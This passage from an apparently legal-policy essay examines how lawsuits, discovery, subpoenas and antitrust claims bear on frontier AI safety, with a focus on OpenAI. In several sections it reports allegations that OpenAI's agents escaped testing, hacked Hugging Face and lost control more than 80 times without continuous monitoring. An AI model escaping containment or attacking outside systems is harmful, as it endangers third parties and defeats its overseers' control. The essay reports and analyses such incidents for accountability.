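A company doesn't need a federal agency's approval before it trains a frontier model, so a plaintiff usually has no official review to challenge. The nearest equivalent is a large developer's duty under SB 53 to follow its own safety framework. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI skipped a step by releasing three models without the risk tiers it had promised. A judge could order OpenAI to publish the tiers before releasing another model, without deciding how dangerous that model was.

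The *Aetna* ruling may help a watchdog group seek such an order through the UCL, if the group can show that it diverted staff time to deal with the breach. The Midas Project might struggle to show this because checking on AI companies is its ordinary work. A group that had to drop other projects to warn its members about an untested model would have a better claim. No court has yet decided whether private plaintiffs can use SB 53 in this way.

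Judges could also examine how a company reached its conclusions. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson argued that a court does not need to understand the collider's physics to ask whether the people who called it safe were independent or had a stake in the answer. A court could ask the same about a developer's safety tests. Florida's request for independent guardrails would partly address this in advance by requiring someone outside OpenAI to review new models.

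These orders would be much easier to get than a freeze, but they would stop less. A developer that had skipped a risk assessment could do the assessment, publish it and release the model. If its framework set no limit on how dangerous a model could be, the developer could release the model even after finding a high risk.

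## Does discovery tell the public what it needs to know?

A plaintiff who accuses a developer of skipping a safety step usually needs the developer's own records to prove it. Discovery can give those records to the plaintiff's lawyers, but most of the records never become public. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI was unusual because it made thousands of pages public, though most of the revelations concerned money and control of the company. An attorney general's investigation produced a more useful fact about safety, which was that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

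### From the developer's files to the public

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer writes a memo warning that agents could escape from a test environment. A year later, a company sues the developer because an escaped agent attacked it, and the case survives a motion to dismiss. The plaintiff's lawyers request every document about the security of that environment. In federal court the developer has 30 days to respond, and it will probably object that the request is too broad. The two sides then bargain over whose files to search and which search terms to use. If they can't agree, a judge decides whether the documents are relevant and worth the expense of finding them.

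The developer can also withhold privileged documents, mainly confidential legal advice and material prepared for a lawsuit. The engineer's memo wouldn't qualify just because the engineer sent a copy to a lawyer. It is harder to say whether a report written after an escape would qualify. After a hacker took the data of about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's lawyers had a security firm investigate, and the bank claimed the firm's report was privileged. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have needed such a report even if nobody had sued.

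The plaintiff's lawyers can now read the memo, but they usually can't publish it. In most large cases a protective order lets each side mark its documents confidential, and companies tend to mark a great many. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge could stop even a newspaper from publishing what it had obtained as a party to a lawsuit.

The public is more likely to see the memo once someone files it with the court. In the federal courts of the western states, a company needs compelling reasons to seal a document filed with a motion that could decide the case. Protecting a trade secret can qualify, but the company can't seal a document just because it's embarrassing. Almost everything the jury sees at trial is public.

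Only about 1% of federal civil cases reach a trial, so most documents stay confidential under the protective order. A case that a judge dismisses at the outset usually produces no documents. After a settlement, the lawyers generally have to return or destroy the documents they received. The model order of the federal court where Musk sued gives them 60 days to do so. The tobacco archives exist because the plaintiffs fought for publication and wrote it into their settlements.

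Two of the states suing OpenAI have more open rules. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars judges from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and a Texas court rule presumes that even some unfiled discovery about public health or safety is open to the public. These rules could make the Florida and Texas cases more informative than California's. But Florida's law covers only hazards that have caused injury and are likely to cause more, so OpenAI could argue that a danger it has fixed no longer counts.

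### What *Musk v. OpenAI* made public

The first large release came in January 2026, before the trial. It included parts of the depositions (sworn pretrial interviews) of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and former technology chief Mira Murati, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). More documents followed during the trial, and The Verge (2026) kept a running list. If the parties had settled in 2025, most of this material would probably still be private.

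The best-known document is Brockman's journal, which the public learned of only that January, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. In 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the nonprofit" from Musk and convert it without him, and he testified that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*, 2026).

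Other disclosures were about wealth and office politics. Heath reported that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when he and other directors fired Altman in November 2023. During those days Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). Musk's texts with Mark Zuckerberg also became public.

The evidence about money isn't trivial, because it bears on whether OpenAI's founders meant to keep their mission commitment. But it doesn't help anyone judge whether a model is safe. The testimony about safety was much thinner:

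- **A skipped review.** Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).
- **An early release in India.** The deployment of GPT-4 there was one of the things that worried the board before it fired Altman, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.
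- **Disbanded teams.** Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that in 2024 OpenAI closed her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and another that worked on keeping AI under human control (Piedmont Exedra).
- **Weak oversight.** Former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

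Journalists had already reported most of this. The closure of both teams was public in 2024, and Keach Hagey described the dispute over the safety review in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. The trial added sworn testimony and cross-examination. Campbell, for example, acknowledged under cross-examination that developing commercial AI takes a lot of computing power, but said the mission didn't necessarily require it.

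Some of the safety testimony the jury heard was opinion based on assumed facts. Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer was about how boards should behave and wasn't evidence that Altman had done these things. Proof of that depended on witnesses such as Murati, and the jury never had to decide whether to believe her.

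Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks of testimony. Each side also chose which passages to publicize. After Musk quoted Brockman's journal in a court filing, OpenAI published its own account in *The truth Elon left out*.

A plaintiff can demand only what is relevant to the claim. Musk's main claim was about a charity's money, so his lawyers had little reason to ask how OpenAI monitored its agents or who could shut them down. The safety episodes they raised dated from 2024 or earlier, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face two months after the verdict ran on much newer models.

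### What California learned with a subpoena

An attorney general with a subpoena can see documents without first surviving a motion to dismiss. But when the Iowa Attorney General and others wrote to OpenAI about the attack in August, they were still relying on the press. Their letter cited a Reuters story in which unnamed sources said OpenAI had failed to notice its agent hacking for days.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's September subpoena covered incidents resulting from OpenAI's operations and models generally, not only that attack, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

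In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He alleges that it mostly sent him public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some of the incidents in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported this as an accusation of obstruction, on which no judge has ruled. According to Barmann, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep sharing information.

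OpenAI told Bonta's office that there had been more than 80 losses of control, but the public can't tell from that number how long each one lasted, which safeguard failed, or whether OpenAI let the same failure happen twice. Bonta said at his press conference that the company hadn't provided detailed information about dozens of incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

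Bonta alleges in the complaint that the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were among about 1,200 that had taken part in a message board, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. He says the training pause that OpenAI announced after Florida asked for an injunction lasted from September 25 to October 1.

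If a company defies a subpoena, California's attorney general can ask a judge to enforce it. Now that Bonta has sued, he can also use ordinary discovery. But the public learns a company's answers to a subpoena only if the attorney general acts on them, because California law generally forbids officials to reveal the contents of subpoenaed private documents except to their superiors or in a legal proceeding. If Bonta had dropped the investigation, the public might never have learned the number.

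The same could happen in a larger investigation. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on its advertising, its handling of health data, its treatment of minors and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating. If the investigation ends in a settlement, the public will see those records only if the states insist on publishing them.

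### Which route reveals more about safety

California's investigation revealed more about current safety practice in two months than Musk's suit did in more than two years, partly because Bonta asked about safety and Musk's lawyers mostly did not. A family that sues over a chatbot's design could learn a lot about how the developer tested it, but the leading chatbot cases have so far settled or remain unfinished.

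Diego Zambrano, a law professor at Stanford, is more hopeful about private discovery. In *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), he argues that when Congress relies on private plaintiffs to enforce a statute, their discovery partly substitutes for an agency's subpoena power. In his account, it forces companies to disclose a lot of information, which deters wrongdoing and can change how a whole industry behaves. Private plaintiffs can enforce California's companion chatbot law, so their discovery could test whether operators follow their suicide protocols. Zambrano's argument applies less well to SB 53, under which only the attorney general can seek penalties.

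The public can also get information without a lawsuit, through laws that make developers report incidents and through embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

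| Route | When it starts | What it reaches | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private discovery | After the case survives early motions | Records relevant to the claim | Mainly what the parties file or use at trial |
| Investigative subpoena | Before any suit | Records relevant to the investigation | Usually nothing unless the state sues or settles |
| Mandatory incident report | Soon after an incident | Incidents that meet the law's definition | Often only summaries |
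| Embedded evaluator | While the company is developing a model | Whatever the company agrees to show | The evaluator's report, with any redactions |

Evaluators can test an unreleased model and ask an engineer why an alarm failed, while a plaintiff mostly gets existing records, often about a model the company has since replaced. Evaluators can also compare developers. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing. This is a more general finding about safety practice than anything that came out of the Musk trial.

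However, evaluators need the company's invitation, and a developer with something to hide may not give it. Incident reports are compulsory, but a legislature can define "incident" too narrowly, as California did. Discovery remains the best way to find what a company would never volunteer, such as an email in which a manager overrules a safety team.

### Twenty million conversations

Discovery can expose the private information of people who have nothing to do with the case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers asked for 120 million user conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million instead, and later said it would search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

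In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations in dispute, after removing information that identified users. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them were irrelevant, which would leave about 2,000 that mattered. But calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles also requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't, and those may help OpenAI show that its use of the articles was fair. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

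The lawyers must keep the conversations confidential, and OpenAI has removed names and similar details. That reduces the harm to users but doesn't eliminate it, since a person describing a divorce or an illness can be recognizable without a name. An earlier order by Wang, in May 2025, required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. That requirement ended for new conversations in September.

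A sample like this could also help with safety. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the same share of these 20 million conversations did, the sample would include 10,000 of them, enough to study how often ChatGPT responded badly. The publishers' lawyers can't give these conversations to researchers, because the protective order limits the use of the sample to the copyright case. The families suing OpenAI would need their own order and would have to justify reading the most private conversations in the sample.

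### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Defendants can use discovery too. In 2025 OpenAI used the Musk case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits, including the Midas Project and Encode, both of which had criticized it. A sheriff's deputy served the subpoena on Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, according to a story summarized in FeedBagel's *42 State Attorneys General Launch Coordinated Probe Into OpenAI*.

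OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI had also demanded its messages about SB 53, then before California's legislature. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund his group. But OpenAI also wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees the group had talked to about the restructuring.

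The question about funding was reasonable, at least for a group that had taken a side in the case. The demand about SB 53 is much harder to defend, because a bill introduced in 2025 had no obvious connection to what Musk was promised a decade earlier. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Calvin said that October that Encode had refused to hand over documents and that OpenAI never replied to its objections, so no judge had to rule on them. He added that a magistrate judge had criticized OpenAI's conduct in discovery more broadly. The nonprofits had a good legal argument, because the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) that the First Amendment gives a political campaign's internal communications some protection from discovery. But a small group has to pay a lawyer to make that argument, and former employees may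 be less willing to talk to the group if they think OpenAI could get their names. Subpoenas like these could therefore weaken the outside monitoring that SB 53 partly depends on. The Midas Project, for example, later accused OpenAI of breaking that law.

### Whether fear of discovery keeps risks off paper

There is good evidence that companies avoid creating records that a plaintiff could use against them, as van der Merwe and colleagues feared AI developers would. When Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he said he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Google had trained employees to avoid certain words and had let many internal chats be deleted automatically after a day.

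Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because it also involves investigating intrusions. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that after a breach, lawyers often take charge of the investigation to keep its results privileged. Some tell the investigators to make no recommendations, or to write no report at all. The company is then less likely to learn how to prevent the next attack. A developer investigating an escaped agent would be tempted to handle its investigation the same way.

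The evidence from hospitals is more encouraging. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, surveyed hospital staff across the United States and interviewed 35 people responsible for patient safety and legal risk. She found that hospitals were becoming more open with patients and staff despite malpractice suits, which many people believed made hospitals hide their errors. She also found that hospitals used the suits to find weaknesses that their other reporting systems had missed. In *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), she found similar benefits in the few police departments that systematically studied the suits against them.

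AI developers could learn from lawsuits in the same way. To answer the Raines' complaint, OpenAI had to assemble one user's whole history. A safety team could look for shared failures across dozens of such histories. But state and federal laws shield many of hospitals' internal safety reviews from discovery. AI developers have no comparable protection, so they may be more likely to hide problems than Schwartz's findings suggest.

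Safety records can also help a defendant. A developer accused of negligence can show the tests it ran and explain why it thought a release was safe, while one with no records has to rely on employees' memories. Directors accused of ignoring a danger need minutes that show they discussed it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to shield a shipping company's routine safety reviews from discovery, partly because companies have many other reasons to conduct them. That reasoning is stronger for routine tests, which a company needs to run its business, than for an engineer's frank email saying that a model isn't ready, since the engineer can express the same worry in a phone call.

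A law could also encourage candor by limiting how plaintiffs use safety records. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of suits for damages but lets plaintiffs use the factual evidence. Under a similar rule for AI, engineers could write candidly about why an agent had escaped, and the company it attacked could still get the logs.

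## What changes when the plaintiff is a rival or has another aim?

Musk's suit made thousands of pages of OpenAI's internal papers public, and Musk owns a company that competes with OpenAI. A competitor may want to slow or distract a rival whether or not the public benefits. Others who bring or fund lawsuits have their own aims. Some subscribers want better models sooner, some developers want to get rid of a state law, and investors who pay for lawsuits want a share of the winnings.

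### Musk's companies against OpenAI

In February 2025, while Musk's suit over OpenAI's mission was pending, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling assets. Altman refused within hours, and OpenAI's board formally rejected the bid four days later. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board kept the charity's mission and stopped the conversion.

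The bid could have helped the charity even if Musk meant to hurt the company. OpenAI was then planning to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control. A charity has to get fair value for what it gives up, so a high offer makes a low price harder to defend. Press reports in late 2024 put the nonprofit's likely share at about 25% of a company worth $157 billion, or roughly $39 billion. The nonprofit came out of the restructuring with about 26%, so there is little sign that the bid won it a larger share. Its stake was worth far more by then because OpenAI's value had risen.

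OpenAI filed counterclaims in April 2025, calling Musk's bid a sham and accusing him of using press attacks, a demand for corporate records and legal claims to damage its business. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go ahead that August. The same month, OpenAI told the court that Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg about helping to finance the bid, which Meta did not join. The jury's verdict in May 2026 was about whether Musk had sued in time, so it doesn't settle whether the bid was genuine.

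xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 for allegedly taking its trade secrets, including source code, by hiring its employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. The second focused on one former senior engineer. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to reveal anything confidential about Grok, xAI's chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew the engineer might have done so. She thought it would be "futile" for xAI to continue.

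Musk's social network X Corp. and xAI had also sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas, alleging that the defendants had conspired to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone, and Musk's companies said this kept competitors such as Grok away from users. That claim became harder to make in January 2026, when Apple announced that it would base its own AI models on Google's Gemini.

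Apple settled in September 2026, but the claims against OpenAI continued (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). OpenAI urgently asked to see the terms, which it thought might undermine the rest of the case (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). Judge Mark Pittman had the parties give him a copy to read privately (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*), then ruled that the settlement wasn't relevant (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). Outsiders can't tell whether Apple agreed to offer Grok alongside ChatGPT, which would give iPhone users a choice, or paid cash, which would give them nothing.

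A jury will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

### Sabotage, or the one plaintiff who could afford it

OpenAI thinks Musk uses the courts to hold back a competitor, and there is some evidence for this. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Of the three suits his side brought, only one concerned OpenAI's mission, and none was mainly about how OpenAI tests its models.

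Weakening OpenAI would improve safety only if its customers and engineers moved to a more careful developer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Musk has helped fund, gave OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D in its December 2025 safety index. These grades are rough, but they give no reason to think the public would be safer if xAI took OpenAI's place.

On the other reading, hardly anyone else could have brought the case over the mission. Musk had donated the money, kept the founders' emails and could afford a trial against some of the most expensive lawyers in the country. California's attorney general had declined to join. The central claim was also strong enough to reach a jury.

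American law sometimes deliberately relies on rivals to sue. Under the Lanham Act, a federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, a company that loses sales because of a competitor's false claims can sue, but the deceived consumers can't. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the US Supreme Court let a juice company sue over a competitor's label even though a federal agency regulated such labels. The Court reasoned in part that competitors may notice unfair practices sooner than regulators do. In principle, an AI developer could sue a rival for advertising a safety test that the rival never ran.

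However, developers have a reason not to sue each other over agents that escape from a test. A company whose own agents have escaped, or might, would help create a rule that its competitors could use against it. Developers are therefore more likely to sue each other over employees, code and access to customers, where winning doesn't carry that risk.

Both readings of Musk's conduct can be true. His motive is weak evidence about whether OpenAI broke its promise, but a better guide to which claims he will choose and what might persuade him to stop.

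### The subscribers who object to a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and triple damages. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is at an early stage.

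Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors usually violate it when they agree to produce less or to fix prices. The subscribers argue that an agreement to improve a product more slowly has the same effect, because they pay the same monthly fee for a worse service than competition would have given them. They have to prove that an agreement existed, that it unreasonably restrained competition, and that it cost them money.

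Their evidence consists of public statements and press reports. In their complaint, they describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were breaking the law. That seems unfair to Amodei, since a cautious company would ask for permission, but it is a more reasonable criticism of going ahead without it.

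The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements. This worry has precedents in the car industry. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. The AI developers' proposal differs from these agreements because it would hold back the dangerous product itself rather than the equipment that makes it safer.

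A court order against coordination would make such a delay harder. A developer that delays a model alone for three months may lose customers to those that don't, but if all four delay, none loses customers to the others. If the subscribers won the order, each company could still choose to be careful alone, but it would risk losing customers, which is the pressure the developers say they can't resist.

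### The developers' defenses

The developers will probably deny that they agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that an antitrust complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just companies behaving alike. Executives who praise an essay haven't thereby agreed on which models to delay or for how long. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work could be more damaging, depending on what the work was. The subscribers have a much better case if the companies discussed release dates than if they only exchanged methods for containing agents, which wouldn't limit output.

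They can also rely on the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, a constitutional rule that lets competitors lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. The doctrine should protect their calls for regulation, but it would not protect a private agreement to act as if the regulation already existed.

The most natural defense of a slowdown, that it is safer, is legally one of the weakest. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. The developers would have to argue that cooperation improves competition, for example because businesses will buy more AI agents once the industry has a trustworthy common test. That is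 a good argument for sharing a test, but it does little to justify a shared delay.

Even if the defendants lost on all these points, the subscribers would have trouble proving they were harmed. They would need to show which models they would have had without the agreement, and how much better those models would have been for someone paying $20 a month.

### What government clearance would change

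A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to sue over a plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. Neither binds a private plaintiff, so a letter issued in August would not have prevented the subscribers from suing in September.

| Kind of clearance | Effect on the federal government | Effect on subscribers' suits |
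| --- | --- | --- |
| Business review letter or FTC opinion | The agency is unlikely to sue | Doesn't block them, though a judge may find the reasoning persuasive |
| Notice of a joint research venture under a 1984 law | It can still sue | Cuts triple damages to single damages, if the law covers the venture |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Gives companies a defense if they follow the agreement | Same defense |
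| Exemption passed by Congress | Can block suits within its terms | Same |

The Defense Production Act may be the most useful existing legal route. It lets companies cooperate for national defense once the government has approved their agreement and found that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The companies then have to show that they stayed within the agreement. The law on joint research is a worse fit because it covers agreements to develop things together rather than agreements not to develop them.

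Informal encouragement from officials does not protect competitors from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices, although they said federal officials had known and approved. The White House accord may therefore not protect the developers who signed it in September if they agree on anything further.

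Congress and the administration have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Senators tried to add a narrow one to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies, according to Huamani. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an antitrust shield (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

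Antitrust specialists disagree less than the politicians do. Most of the specialists who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that agencies have no expertise in weighing competition against safety, and that accepting one such excuse would invite many others. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks because legal uncertainty may deter that work.

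Guidance is probably enough for sharing test methods and warnings about escaped agents, which the law mostly allows already. It is not enough for a joint delay, because private plaintiffs can sue as well as the agencies, as the subscribers' suit shows. A developer that wants to coordinate on pace needs an exemption, an approved agreement or a legal order to slow down.

### Suing to remove a law

A developer can also sue a state over its AI laws, as xAI did in Colorado. The state's 2024 law would have required developers of AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Justice Department sided with xAI, and the state repealed the disputed provision before any court had ruled on it.

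That law was about discrimination, so its repeal didn't weaken any commitment about testing or containing models. The method of challenging a state law in court matters more. A state has to pay to defend its law, and if it loses on constitutional grounds, it usually has to pay the company's lawyers too. One company can bear that risk more easily than a small state can, and if the company wins, every other developer benefits.

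Laws that make companies publish information are particularly open to legal challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X Corp. against the part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation. The court thought this requirement probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. California settled the next year, agreed not to enforce that part and paid about $345,000 of X's legal fees. In December 2025 xAI sued California over another law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

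A developer could try the same argument against SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework. California would have a stronger defense this time, because describing how a company secures its models is closer to ordinary factual disclosure than defining hate speech is. But a risk assessment also contains judgments about the future, and a court might treat those as opinions. If the state then dropped the duty to publish, outside groups would lose their best way to notice when a developer breaks a promise.

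### How courts screen out abusive suits

Judges have several ways to stop lawsuits brought for the wrong reasons, but most depend on how weak the claim is.

The *Noerr-Pennington* rule that protects lobbying also protects lawsuits, so a company normally can't use antitrust law against a competitor just for suing it. The exception is sham lawsuits, for which the Supreme Court set a two-part test in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). First, the suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person could realistically have expected to win. The court looks at motive only if the suit is baseless, to see whether the plaintiff was using the process itself, such as its cost and delay, to hurt a competitor.

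Musk's case over the mission clearly isn't baseless, because a judge called it a toss-up. xAI's trade secret case is weaker, but losing twice doesn't prove that nobody could have expected to win. When a company files many suits, the Ninth Circuit asks instead whether the company had a policy of filing them regardless of merit. In a 1994 case, it found no sham where unions had won 15 of 29 proceedings. The three suits here don't look like such a policy, since one reached trial and another is about to. So it was sensible for OpenAI to base its counterclaims partly on the bid, since an offer to buy a company isn't a lawsuit.

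Antitrust plaintiffs also have to show antitrust injury, which is a loss caused by reduced competition. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), bowling alley owners complained that Brunswick had bought failing rival alleys and kept them open. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because their losses came from increased competition. Musk's companies must therefore prove that the deal between Apple and OpenAI harmed competition among chatbots, not just that Grok lost users to ChatGPT. The same rule would probably stop a developer outside the slowdown from suing over it, because slower competitors would help its business, but the rule wouldn't stop subscribers.

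A third protection, for critics, comes from anti-SLAPP laws, which California and many other states have passed against suits that punish people for speaking on public issues. In California the defendant can ask the judge to strike such a claim early, and the plaintiff must then show a reasonable chance of winning or pay the defendant's legal fees. X Corp. lost this way in 2024 in its suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate over critical research. The judge wrote that the case was about punishing speech.

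The protection depends on where the plaintiff sues. X Corp. had sued another critic, Media Matters, in federal court in Fort Worth, where judges don't apply the Texas version of the law. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 and blamed its legal battles. The same could happen to a small organization that monitors AI developers. These statutes also offer limited help against subpoenas like those OpenAI sent to nonprofits, because a subpoena isn't a claim that a judge can strike out.

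So the screens stop hopeless claims and some attacks on speech, but they let through a suit that has a credible legal argument and a harmful aim. The slowdown case may be such a suit.

### Who pays for the lawsuit

Most injured people can't pay a lawyer by the hour. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of the winnings, often a third, and gets nothing after a loss. If a chatbot case costs the lawyer $3 million to bring and has a 25% chance of success, the lawyer needs a $12 million fee to break even, which at a one-third share means winning $36 million. A case over a few deaths might win that much, but a case over a skipped risk assessment that hurt no one never would.

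The fee also affects what the two sides settle for. If a developer offers either $9 million, or $6 million plus yearly outside tests of its chatbot, the lawyer gets $3 million from the first offer and $2 million from the second. The family decides, and some parents would gladly give up $2 million of their own share for the tests. But they will usually ask for advice from their lawyer, who would earn $1 million more from the first offer.

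California reduces this bias when a plaintiff enforces an important public right. A judge can order the losing side to pay the plaintiff's legal fees, even if the plaintiff won no money. The plaintiff can sometimes collect fees without a judgment, if the suit caused the defendant to change its behavior. The nonprofits that want to stop new frontier models could benefit from this rule, but only if they succeed.

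Class actions can be worth far more to the lawyers than to any one client. If 30 million subscribers each lost 5% of a $20 monthly fee for a year, their losses would be $12 each, or $360 million together. Tripled damages would be $1.08 billion, and a 25% fee would give the lawyers $270 million. Each subscriber would get at most $27. Class actions exist because nobody would sue alone for so little, but the small payout also gives class members little reason to watch what the lawyers agree to.

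Outside funders add another interest because they pay for a suit in return for a share of the proceeds. In the United States they manage roughly $16 billion. In 2022 Burford Capital, which had put $140 million into antitrust suits by the food distributor Sysco, objected to settlements it thought were too low. Sysco eventually transferred its claims to a Burford affiliate. A funder like Burford might reject a settlement with a modest payment and good safety terms because it would earn a share only of the payment.

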